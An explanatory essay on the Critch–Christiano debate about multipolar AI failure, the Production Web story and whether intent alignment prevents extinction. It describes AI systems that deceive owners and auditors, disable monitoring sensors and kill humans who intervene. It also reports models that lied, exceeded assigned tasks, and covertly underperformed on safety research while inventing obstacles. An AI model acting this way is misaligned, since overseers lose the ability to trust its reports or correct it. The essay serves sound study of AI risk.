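# Christiano and Critch on whether multipolar AI failures reduce to intent misalignment

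## What did Critch and Christiano disagree about?

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powerful AI-enabled actors coexist and none dominates. On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post contains several stories of such futures, in which many companies or states compete using AI and humanity dies out, although no single person or machine is the cause. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, argued in the comments that the AI systems in the main story were failing their own owners, and that AI which tried to do what its owners wanted would have prevented the extinction.

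Their argument about the story was also about how much danger alignment research can remove. In Christiano's view, work on getting one AI system to serve one owner also removes much of the danger from many systems interacting. Critch thinks people could still lose control of the economy they depend on even if that work goes well.

### Intent alignment and delegation

Christiano's central term is intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers A's motives but not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano called the definition extremely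 imprecise, and thought "what H wants" was even harder to pin down than "trying".

Under Christiano's narrow definition of "alignment", his claim that misalignment is to blame in Critch's story could be false, because systems that try to serve their owners might still cause a disaster together. Some people use the word for the whole problem of building AI that produces good outcomes, a usage Christiano rejects. Under that broader definition, every AI catastrophe is a case of misalignment, so blaming misalignment for Critch's story would be uninformative.

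Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and classify it by the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second. In single-single delegation, one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system. In multi-multi delegation, many stakeholders rely on many systems. The mixed cases are single-multi and multi-single. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as a single human, though Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds. Single-single alignment is the alignment of one AI system with one principal, the person or body it acts for. In Critch's main story, the principal is usually a company's board.

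Critch and Krueger doubt that single-single delegation would last long. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to replicate it. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. They don't try to settle whether humanity would cope. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. They also cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' trading algorithms. They conclude that it would be wise to work out the technical problems of multi-multi delegation before the world needs the answers. They also anticipated an objection like Christiano's,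 noting that after an extinction caused by AI, one could easily argue that the system had not done what humans would have wanted.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

In March 2021, Critch added concrete stories of how people could die and a concept to explain them, the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). A RAAP tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route and the rest follow, but who is at the front changes along the way.

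On the walk, Critch says, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to stop one member from going. He suggests that, similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop some processes that lead to extinction. It might even be harder than changing the structure in which all the systems and companies operate. He therefore treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of an interaction to produce a wanted result.

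The analogy fits only loosely, because the walkers all want dinner and that shared goal brings the straggler back. In Critch's main story, almost nobody wants the outcome the process leads to, so something other than a common goal has to keep everyone following it.

### The Production Web

In that story, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff and even resolve conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Firms that hold back fall behind, so every firm faces pressure to automate.

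The most automated firms close deals faster, and more and more of those deals are with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, electricity and a site. Together they form a small economy that can run without input from other companies. One of these firms adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the firms. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.

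People lose oversight of the firms while life is good and goods are abundant and very cheap. Each firm's objective looks roughly like "maximizing production" in its sector, but the real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that formed during the early boom. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose their paper trail. Antitrust law is guided by consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too essential to meeting basic needs for anyone to stop them. The firms no longer have to keep people content, and they gradually deplete or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such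 as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch calls this story version 1a and then gives two variants. In version 1b, engineering is automated before management. Coding assistants replace engineers and sometimes chief technology officers, and the software that makes management decisions comes later. In version 1c, human institutions perform better. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's business, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments can't find a way to do it without civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. All three versions end in the same depletion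 of resources.

Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce leads to the same ending even if the details of the story change. He describes this pressure as a control loop that favours faster and more powerful production processes and eliminates slower ones, including humans. The loop does this whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks are replaced or automated. The web escapes human control if banks and governments fall behind at some point.

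Critch wrote all three versions himself, so their agreement illustrates robustness but cannot establish it. The jobs and institutions vary between versions, but besides competition, all three include firms that end up with opaque objectives geared to production. None of them covers the case where the software reliably tries to do what the firms' owners want, which is the one change Christiano cared about.

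### Two causal attributions, and structural risk

Critch offers two explanations of the same catastrophe. The agent-focused explanation is that the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant role and none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world, and eventually from existing. He compares the two to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. The agent-focused remedy is to give all the agents strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction. The agent-agnostic remedy is to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for the agents to interact. Critch calls both types of intervention "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary", and concedes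 that what counts as tolerable still needs to be worked out.

The agent-focused remedy is close to intent alignment but not identical to it. An intent-aligned system avoids human extinction only because its owner wants to live. Hardly any shareholder wants to die, so the difference is small. But the system's behavior still depends on what its owners want, and owners under competitive pressure may give orders they would rather not give.

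Critch relates his idea to the structural perspective on AI risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories focus only on the last step before the harm. A structural perspective examines how AI shapes its users' environment and incentives, and how those in turn shape AI. Structural risk comes from the relations and incentives between actors more than from one actor's malice or error. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would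 leave the level of risk basically unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

In his post, Critch credits them with a fairly agent-agnostic view but says they pay little attention to the control loops that keep a bad process going. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) treats one of its own formulations as essentially the same idea as a RAAP, and warns that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes would have vague boundaries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risk more narrowly, as harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. It puts these harms outside its scope, adding only that better alignment techniques would improve our ability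 to implement solutions. The Production Web develops slowly enough to fit this definition, but part of Critch and Christiano's disagreement is whether any AI intends the harm.

The structural perspective does not directly contradict Christiano. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider a change in one agent, and Critch's warning is about aligning "this or that" system, whereas Christiano proposes aligning every firm's AI with that firm's owners. A single cautious company in the Production Web would lose ground to the rest, but this does not show that a whole economy of aligned companies would have the same outcome.

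### What Christiano claimed, and three readings of it

Christiano stated the limits of his thesis most clearly in April 2021, in the comments on his own failure story about AI systems that make things look good to humans. He wrote that AI progress poses or worsens many existential risks that go beyond intent alignment, but he thought intent alignment would be enough to avoid the concern in the Production Web. In that sentence he did not mention Critch's other stories, such as the Flash War, in which automated deterrence sets off a catastrophic war.

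Christiano meant these limits seriously. In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He called this a minority of humanity's expected shortfall from its potential. He also named other dangers, including wars in a world that AI has sped up enormously, and a subtler worry that AI will change how people work out what they value. A society that went wrong in that second way would be happy with where it was, and there would be no outsider to tell it to try again.

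To say that a multipolar failure "reduces to" misalignment can mean three things, which the thread often runs together:

1. The AI systems in the stories are misaligned.
2. Aligning each system with its owner would prevent the outcome.
3. Alignment is the better use of an additional researcher.

Christiano accepts the first claim outright for the Production Web. Critch accepts it too, but because he sees alignment as a matter of degree, he would have called the firms "imperfectly aligned", though he was happy to let Christiano say "misaligned". The harder question is how far the systems, especially the automated chief executive that answers to a board, fall short of what their owners want.

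The second claim is Christiano's thesis, and the two do disagree about it, but less than the stories suggest. Critch agreed with a commenter that the Production Web needs failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and would stop being plausible if either became much less severe. But he doubts that companies will wait for good enough alignment. He expected them to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to protect each owner's competitive advantage, which is a lower bar than being safe for everyone when all companies do the same. In an earlier discussion, he had put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

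Critch rejected the third claim. He argued that technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told, so a newcomer worried about extinction would do more good working on problems with many agents and many stakeholders. He had in mind fields such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and computational social choice, which studies procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision. He said more than once that he was not asking Christiano to change jobs.

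Christiano partly agreed with the third claim. He considered alignment work among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, but did not claim it was the most important thing anyone could work on. He also valued efforts to improve coordination among existing people and institutions, generally more than the two technical fields on Critch's list. But he read Critch's posts as attempts to persuade junior researchers to change direction, and he hoped the exchange in the comments would help them decide.

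## Are the AI systems in Critch's story misaligned?

The exchange began when Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the management assistants in Critch's stories do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. Critch asked whether Kosoy was inferring this only from the bad ending or from a particular decision in which one system failed its owner. He offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made the same decision. Christiano then joined in, agreeing that the story describes few concrete decisions, so it was hard to say which were bad. But he thought the story strongly suggested misalignment, and he went through it asking what an aligned firm would have done.

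In Critch's story, each company roughly maximises production in its sector. Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would have that goal, or anything like it. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible, and he asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition gives firms a reason to produce and save a great deal, but somebody still decides what to do with the proceeds. If some system in the network pursued production for its own sake, Christiano could think of two explanations. Somebody who valued production as a means might have delegated to a system that valued it as an end, which is an ordinary alignment failure. Or a new agent might have arisen from the network as a whole, but Critch had not described what it was like or how it came about.

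One commenter replied that real companies don't aim at their shareholders' benefit either, but at the share price. A shareholder can lose while the price rises, for instance if the company poisons the town where they live or ruins another company they own shares in. This is a believable origin for the production goal, since software trained to do what today's boards reward would start with a slightly wrong target. But it doesn't explain the ending, because, as Christiano pointed out, the firms in the story aren't even maximising profit in the normal sense of real resources that reach the shareholders.

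Christiano also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain the situation to the board once the boards could no longer tell whether their companies were serving people or appeasing them. Even if no firm was getting what it wanted, he argued, each would gain from human help in avoiding a catastrophe. He also asked why the machines, which are still building factories and supplying electricity near the end of the story, would not put the same effort into providing food and oxygen.

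### The board gives up its check-ins

Critch answered that by then the board has given up the meetings where this conversation would happen. In the early years, the board holds alignment check-ins with its chief executive, and the board's corrections keep the system closer to what the board wants. But the check-ins are slow and the firm starts to fall behind its competitors, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them more and more often. Even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Alignment slips a little each time. Each board accepts this at its own firm but wishes the other boards would stop, and they fail to reach an agreement.

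Critch called this chief executive highly aligned because it is following the board's instruction to go faster, though not perfectly aligned. He wasn't sure which word Christiano would use. Christiano called it misaligned. He considered a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting further from what the owner wants a central example of the problem. He would expect this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge anyway. He also saw as clearly misaligned an agent that takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask, even if you could prevent this by checking on it every day, which would stop it from acting quickly. He said the same of an agent that behaves well only while you can check on it, and knows that its actions will lead to your death.

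Christiano considered the systems in the story misaligned because they could do something much better for their principals and, he wrote, "they are aware of that fact, but they don't care".

By this criterion, the early part of Critch's account contains no misalignment. The board decides to drop the check-ins, and a chief executive that warns the board and then obeys is doing what its principal asked. Whether it is misaligned depends on how it behaves afterwards. A system that tries to serve the board but has lost contact with it will make mistakes about what the board wants, like the assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. But it can tell without a meeting that the board members want to go on breathing. If it knows that its firm is using up the oxygen and neither changes course nor tells anyone, ignorance of their wishes doesn't excuse it. Critch could say that one firm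 acting alone can't save the oxygen, so the chief executive had no better option. That might excuse the depletion, but not the failure to warn anyone, since a warning takes almost no effort.

Christiano mentioned that the systems in Critch's story might still be aligned if they, like the humans, can't see what is happening. He found it hard to say why they couldn't see it, and the story doesn't explain it.

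Critch's post does contain some individual decisions of the kind he had asked Kosoy for. In version 1d of the Production Web, a fast variant in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, developers launch automated trading organisations that make deals in a new digital currency. Within months, some of these organisations are running anonymous news sites and leaking information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. Homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. In the second year, lethal drones visit national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. It is hard to see who would have asked for any of this. The organisations barely have principals, and Kosoy's complaint, which mentioned them by name, is strongest here.

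### How far short do the systems fall?

A commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a check-in takes one team a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If it takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano is right to call this a central example of misalignment. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still be too slow for a firm with fast competitors.

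This distinction helps but doesn't settle the matter, because in Christiano's example of the agent that takes your belongings, the daily check might be quick. He objects to the agent needing the check at all. A check that takes little staff time can also slow a company down a lot, which is why the boards in Critch's account give up their check-ins.

Critch thought part of the disagreement came from the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to him to use it for a yes-or-no property, while Critch used it for either a degree of alignment or a process that increases that degree. He thought the yes-or-no usage was unsafe because it encourages people to treat numbers very close to 1 as if they were 1. For example, 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, effectively zero, whereas 1 to the same power is still 1. He accepted that a yes-or-no usage would make sense if sufficiently aligned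 systems tended to become perfectly aligned, but he doubted that many would.

He did not say what the 0.9999 measures. The natural reading is the chance that one decision does no fatal harm, with a million decisions in a row having to go right. An error rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 errors in a million decisions, so the chance of having none is tiny. Going from there to near-certain doom requires assuming that the errors are independent and that every one is fatal. If all the decisions come from copies of one model, which either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, the chance of survival could be as high as 0.9999. It is also about 0.9999 if the errors are independent but people can recover from all except one in a million of them. The calculation is a fair warning about systems that make huge numbers of irreversible decisions with nobody checking, as the Production Web ends up doing, but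 it applies much less to systems whose mistakes people can notice and correct.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single number was too simple to describe it. But he still objected that the systems in Critch's story would score very low on any such scale, and that the story was risky precisely to the extent that they were misaligned.

### Christiano's story, machine by machine

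A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. The story is "outer" because it assumes that the machines' aims are natural extensions of what people trained them to do, an assumption he considered one of the least realistic parts of the story. He also made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

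In the story, machine learning systems take over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. Humans can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. Early on, the systems fail in embarrassing ways. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as it also corrupts the city's communications to make everything look fine. People fix these problems by penalising any deception that comes to light later, and by adding more cameras, more sensors and auditors to check the other auditors. This works for a long time. People are healthier and richer, and no country can stop the boom alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. But machines now build and run the sensors too, and they eventually disable the system for detecting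 problems without leaving a trace in any report. They replace the training data with endless good news, and they stop or kill the humans who try to intervene.

Critch asked Christiano to name a machine in the story and say why it was misaligned. Christiano replied that every single one was, and listed the main decisions that obviously went against what the users wanted:

| System | What it does | Why Christiano calls it misaligned |
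|---|---|---|
| Financial adviser, factory | Runs a Ponzi scheme or fabricates earnings | It knows customers will be unhappy when they find out a few months later |
| Watchdogs | Frighten or reassure people, depending on their training | An aligned watchdog would explain the risks honestly and suggest policies |
| Builders of sensor networks | Insert weaknesses that help attackers keep up appearances | No user wants these weaknesses in any sense |
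| City defences | Admit invaders who help to maintain an illusion of security | People want to be safe, and the illusion does nothing for them |
| Machines that seize cameras and data centres | Make the records show good news | People valued the records only as a sign that things were going well |

Each machine looks for plans that humans will judge to be good in hindsight, and together the machines succeed. None of them is trying to help people but failing because of how it interacts with the others. Christiano accepted that a task like managing a portfolio involves many AI components. But within the Ponzi scheme, some particular component is choosing the wording that will get a financial statement past an auditor, even though it can predict that the user would object. He didn't claim that misalignment was the only cause of the disaster, since deals between institutions or a competent world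 government could also have prevented it.

Christiano's story is clearly about misaligned systems, because he specifies what his machines are trying to do. Critch doesn't specify his firms' motives, which are hidden in opaque networks of parameters, so readers have to infer that his systems are misaligned. One reader of both stories commented that the difference between them is just semantic, since Critch calls the systems aligned in some relevant sense and Christiano calls them misaligned. That is mostly right about the endings, where humans lose control to machines that had seemed to serve them.

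Another comment pointed to a practical difference over whether "constant vigilance" could keep people safe. If the systems are honest but aim at something slightly wrong, such as a complicated measure of profit, then good institutions, close monitoring and weaker competition might keep them in check indefinitely. The commenter thought Critch believed this was sometimes more realistic, whereas Christiano thought it was nearly always easier to fix the misalignment itself. In Christiano's story, people try vigilance, and it works for years before failing. The story shows how monitoring can break down when the monitored systems also build the monitors, though it can't prove that vigilance would fail in reality.

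### Why would companies deploy such systems?

Christiano said the main mystery of Critch's story was why owners would keep using systems that are so bad for them, since Critch also expected companies to have strong incentives to solve single-single alignment. He reminded Critch of an earlier comment that reliability is nearly the only factor in decisions to deploy a technology. In the story, however, companies choose less reliable systems because they are more capable, and the shareholders end up unable to collect any profit.

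Critch replied that a system only has to be reliable enough to protect its owner's competitive advantage. Christiano feared that buyers would settle for less. He thought that for many uses, people would be reasonably satisfied with a system that appeared to do a good job, kept the board happy and passed the best audits that humans can follow. Critch thought owners would get roughly what they paid for and the damage would come from everyone using such systems at once, whereas Christiano thought the system would fool its owner too. They left the question open, partly because, as Critch noted, non-disclosure agreements cover much of what insiders know about companies' plans and standards.

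El and Zou (2025) provide some experimental evidence in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention, and measured what else changed. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated this with political candidates and simulated voters, and with news stories and simulated social media users. GPT-4o then checked the models' output on new material for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

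The trained models generally won more often and also misbehaved more often. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, they beat the untrained model's posts about 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which the paper's abstract reports as a 188.6 per cent increase. Most changes were much smaller. Llama won about 56 per cent of its sales contests, while its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to at most 2.60 per cent. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, although the posts became more popular. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

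Both sides can cite these results. The models became less truthful despite explicit instructions to be truthful, so they were disobeying their users. They had learned to do this by pleasing a judge, much as the machines do in Christiano's story. But a company would train a model this way because of competition. A misleading pitch mostly harms the customers, and a seller who is winning more of them may not complain, which fits Critch's threshold. The experiment can't show whether sellers would accept such a model, because no company in it had to decide whether to deploy one.

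OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026, when it confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

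This supports Critch's view that companies want systems that do what they are told. It also counts against any version of the Production Web in which competition makes every firm deploy its most capable system immediately. But the faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so the company had selfish reasons to wait. We don't know how it would treat a model that served each customer well but harmed everyone else. The case is weak evidence against Christiano, because these faults showed up in testing and he is worried about faults that don't.

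GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, bears more directly on that worry. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its own tests of limited use because the model so often recognised them as tests.

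OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the same model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

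## Can competition push out human interests when each AI serves its owner?

If developers could fix faults like these, Christiano would expect the danger in the Production Web to disappear. Critch thinks competition could still push people out, because entities that use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat entities that also want other things, such as "humans having good relationships with their children". Owners who cared about people would then keep losing to those who didn't, even if every AI served its owner faithfully.

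Christiano replied that a firm that cares about people falls behind only to the extent that caring slows its growth, and he thought the slowdown would be tiny.

### What it costs to have values

Christiano cited an argument about the very long run by Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the thread. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also spread at nearly top speed and start creating happy lives once they have reached the furthest galaxies. Their probes only need some extra instructions, which might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the probes by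 a trillionth. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would cover 9,999,999,999.99. This handicap would matter if the race went on forever, but the expansion of the universe limits the race by putting most galaxies out of reach.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments, provided the patient civilisation has the foresight and self-control to first compete as hard as everyone else.

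The Eudaimonians save resources by waiting until the race is over, but people on Earth can't put off eating and breathing that long. Shulman's argument therefore shows that keeping a goal takes few resources, but not how much it takes to keep a population alive in the meantime. Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values would bring a real advantage early on, while several powers were racing ahead with AI.

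### How fast does a generous owner fall behind?

In Christiano's example, the average savings rate is 99 per cent and one actor saves only 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that actor's share of it has fallen by "about half". He didn't show his working, but a simple model gives a similar figure. If the actor keeps 95 per cent of its wealth over each doubling of the economy and the average actor keeps 99 per cent, each doubling multiplies the actor's share by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, which leaves the actor with 58 per cent of its original share. If the savings rates apply to a continuous flow of income instead, it has 69 per cent. In both cases, the actor is thousands of times richer than when it started.

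Christiano added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might eventually win out, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that wars would redistribute wealth much faster.

Christiano's example assumes that savings rates differ by only four percentage points. He mentioned that the world currently saves about 25 per cent, while entities that seek power might save nearly everything. In the continuous version of the model, an actor that saved 25 per cent in an economy that saved everything would end up with a thousandth of its original share. His argument therefore requires owners who care about people to spend only a small part of their income on people's welfare. He thought this would be enough, because a small fraction of a society's initial wealth could pay for rapidly rising living standards for everyone.

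Whether the share goes on falling depends on how the cost of looking after people changes as the economy grows. A second model, which neither Christiano nor Critch proposed, shows the difference. An actor starts with wealth W₀, earns a return of r a year, and reinvests everything it doesn't spend on keeping people alive. If it spends a fixed amount C a year, its wealth after t years is

W(t) = (W₀ − C/r)·e^(rt) + C/r

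If a generous actor starts with wealth W₀, earns a return of r a year and spends a fixed amount C each year, a rival that starts with the same wealth and spends nothing will have W₀·e^(rt) after t years. The generous actor falls behind the rival by a fraction that levels off at C/(r·W₀). If C is 1 per cent of W₀ and r is 30 per cent, that fraction is 3.3 per cent. If the generous actor instead spends a fixed fraction c of its current wealth each year, its wealth relative to the rival's is e^(−ct), which shrinks towards zero.

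| Yearly spending on people (r = 30%) | Wealth relative to the rival's once the rival has grown 10,000-fold | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% of initial wealth | 97% | 97% |
| Fixed at 10% of initial wealth | 67% | 67% |
| 1% of current wealth | 74% | Towards zero |
| 15% of current wealth | 1% | Towards zero |

A cost that grows with wealth is dangerous only when c is large compared with r. If the cost is 1 per cent of current wealth a year, the actor would take about 460 years to fall to a hundredth of its rival's wealth. By then the rival would have grown by a factor of 10⁶⁰, which is physically impossible. Christiano's savings example has this kind of cost, because its rates stay constant as the economy grows. He assumed the case less favourable to his own argument and still found the decline slow.

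The fixed-cost case gives some support to Critch's worry about the early years. The loss C/(r·W₀) is largest for actors that start poor, and an actor whose returns don't cover C eventually goes broke.

It isn't clear whether the cost of providing humans with land, air and water is fixed or grows with the economy. A stable population needs about the same amount of food and water every year, which suggests a fixed cost. But if machines can use the same land, keeping it as farmland means giving up the income they would have produced there, and that sum grows with the economy. Keeping the air breathable restricts every factory, so it also costs more as industry grows, and no owner can buy clean air alone. On the other hand, machines can work in deserts or in orbit, and a rich economy might be able to grow food and make oxygen in a tiny part of its space. The cost could rise with the economy for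 a while and then level off.

Christiano considered whether a habitable environment could become very expensive relative to economic output, and found no version of this plausible. Neither he nor Critch gave an estimate. The Production Web story ends with the loss of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, so if the AI systems serve their owners, protecting these things must be very expensive for at least part of the story.

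### Cultures A, A′ and B

When Christiano asked Critch what advantage he was imagining, Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture called A′ starts to put efficient business practices ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. A′ comes to dominate A and makes it more productive, for example through fully automated companies, until A threatens B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress A′, and B lets a similar subculture grow to keep up. The technology in this story is aligned with the members of A′, and the problem is that they don't care about preserving humanity.

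Christiano asked why A′ would outcompete B in the first place. Misaligned AI might give A′ an edge, but Critch had ruled out its use. People who want humanity to flourish can also invest their money to gain influence later. Critch answered that for B's members, the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in organisations like those of A′, or to copy them. As such organisations spread, they would coordinate easily because they all want power, and they would have a reason to mislead B about where this was leading. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage by that point. But copying A′ only makes sense if it is already better at gaining influence, which is what he had asked Critch to explain.

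Christiano wondered whether Critch had in mind an argument by the writer Wei Dai. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) noted that companies stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all of a company's workers were AI systems aligned with its chief executive, the company would avoid nearly all the costs that come from workers wanting different things, such as office politics, monitoring, and trades that fail because one side knows more than the other. It could then grow much larger. Dai thought a country might put its whole productive economy under one AI, perhaps serving a single leader, and outcompete countries that refused to.

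Critch said this was a major theme of the Production Web. But Dai's argument favours groups with uniform values, whatever those values are, so a company whose AI workers all served one humane owner would have the same advantage. Critch's conclusion also requires simple goals such as power to be easier to agree on than complicated human ones. Critch did argue that hard-to-express values would be lost when people cooperate badly and that simple ones would replace them. He presented this as a restatement of his point about copying A′, but Christiano called it "a totally different claim".

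Christiano then tested the idea by imagining that the United States and China both have productive widget industries. Critch's account seemed to imply that the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries could, for instance by sharing their know-how. But an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold it, and selling it would also benefit the United States. Similarly, monopolies in the Production Web would charge each other whatever earned them the most profit, whereas divisions of one of Dai's giant companies would supply each other at cost.

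Critch replied only to the point about monopolies. He wrote that two of them could agree on lower prices if both gained. That is true, because a supplier's mark-up can reduce both firms' sales, but two firms that pay their profits to people could make the same deal. Critch's deeper worry was that the parts of a company that succeed at bargaining would be those selected for speed and simplicity. These parts would gradually take over the company, although each of their actions would look good for it at the time. He then said he planned to address the main confusions in a new post. He did not give Christiano an example of how the widget industries would cooperate or explain how A′ first got ahead.

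### Owners who accept human extinction

In a 2024 essay about why he was working in healthcare technology, Critch put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at about 85 per cent. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, and the other 50 to a slower process he called industrial dehumanization, in which companies automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He expected most of the risk from industrial dehumanization to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

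Critch now based his argument on people who would tolerate the replacement of humanity, rather than on boards that want to survive but can't reach an agreement. He expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to have this attitude, which he called successionism, and to gain power from the replacement until they died too. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. AI that obeyed such people would be aligned with its owners, so he argued that making AI obedient wouldn't remove this risk.

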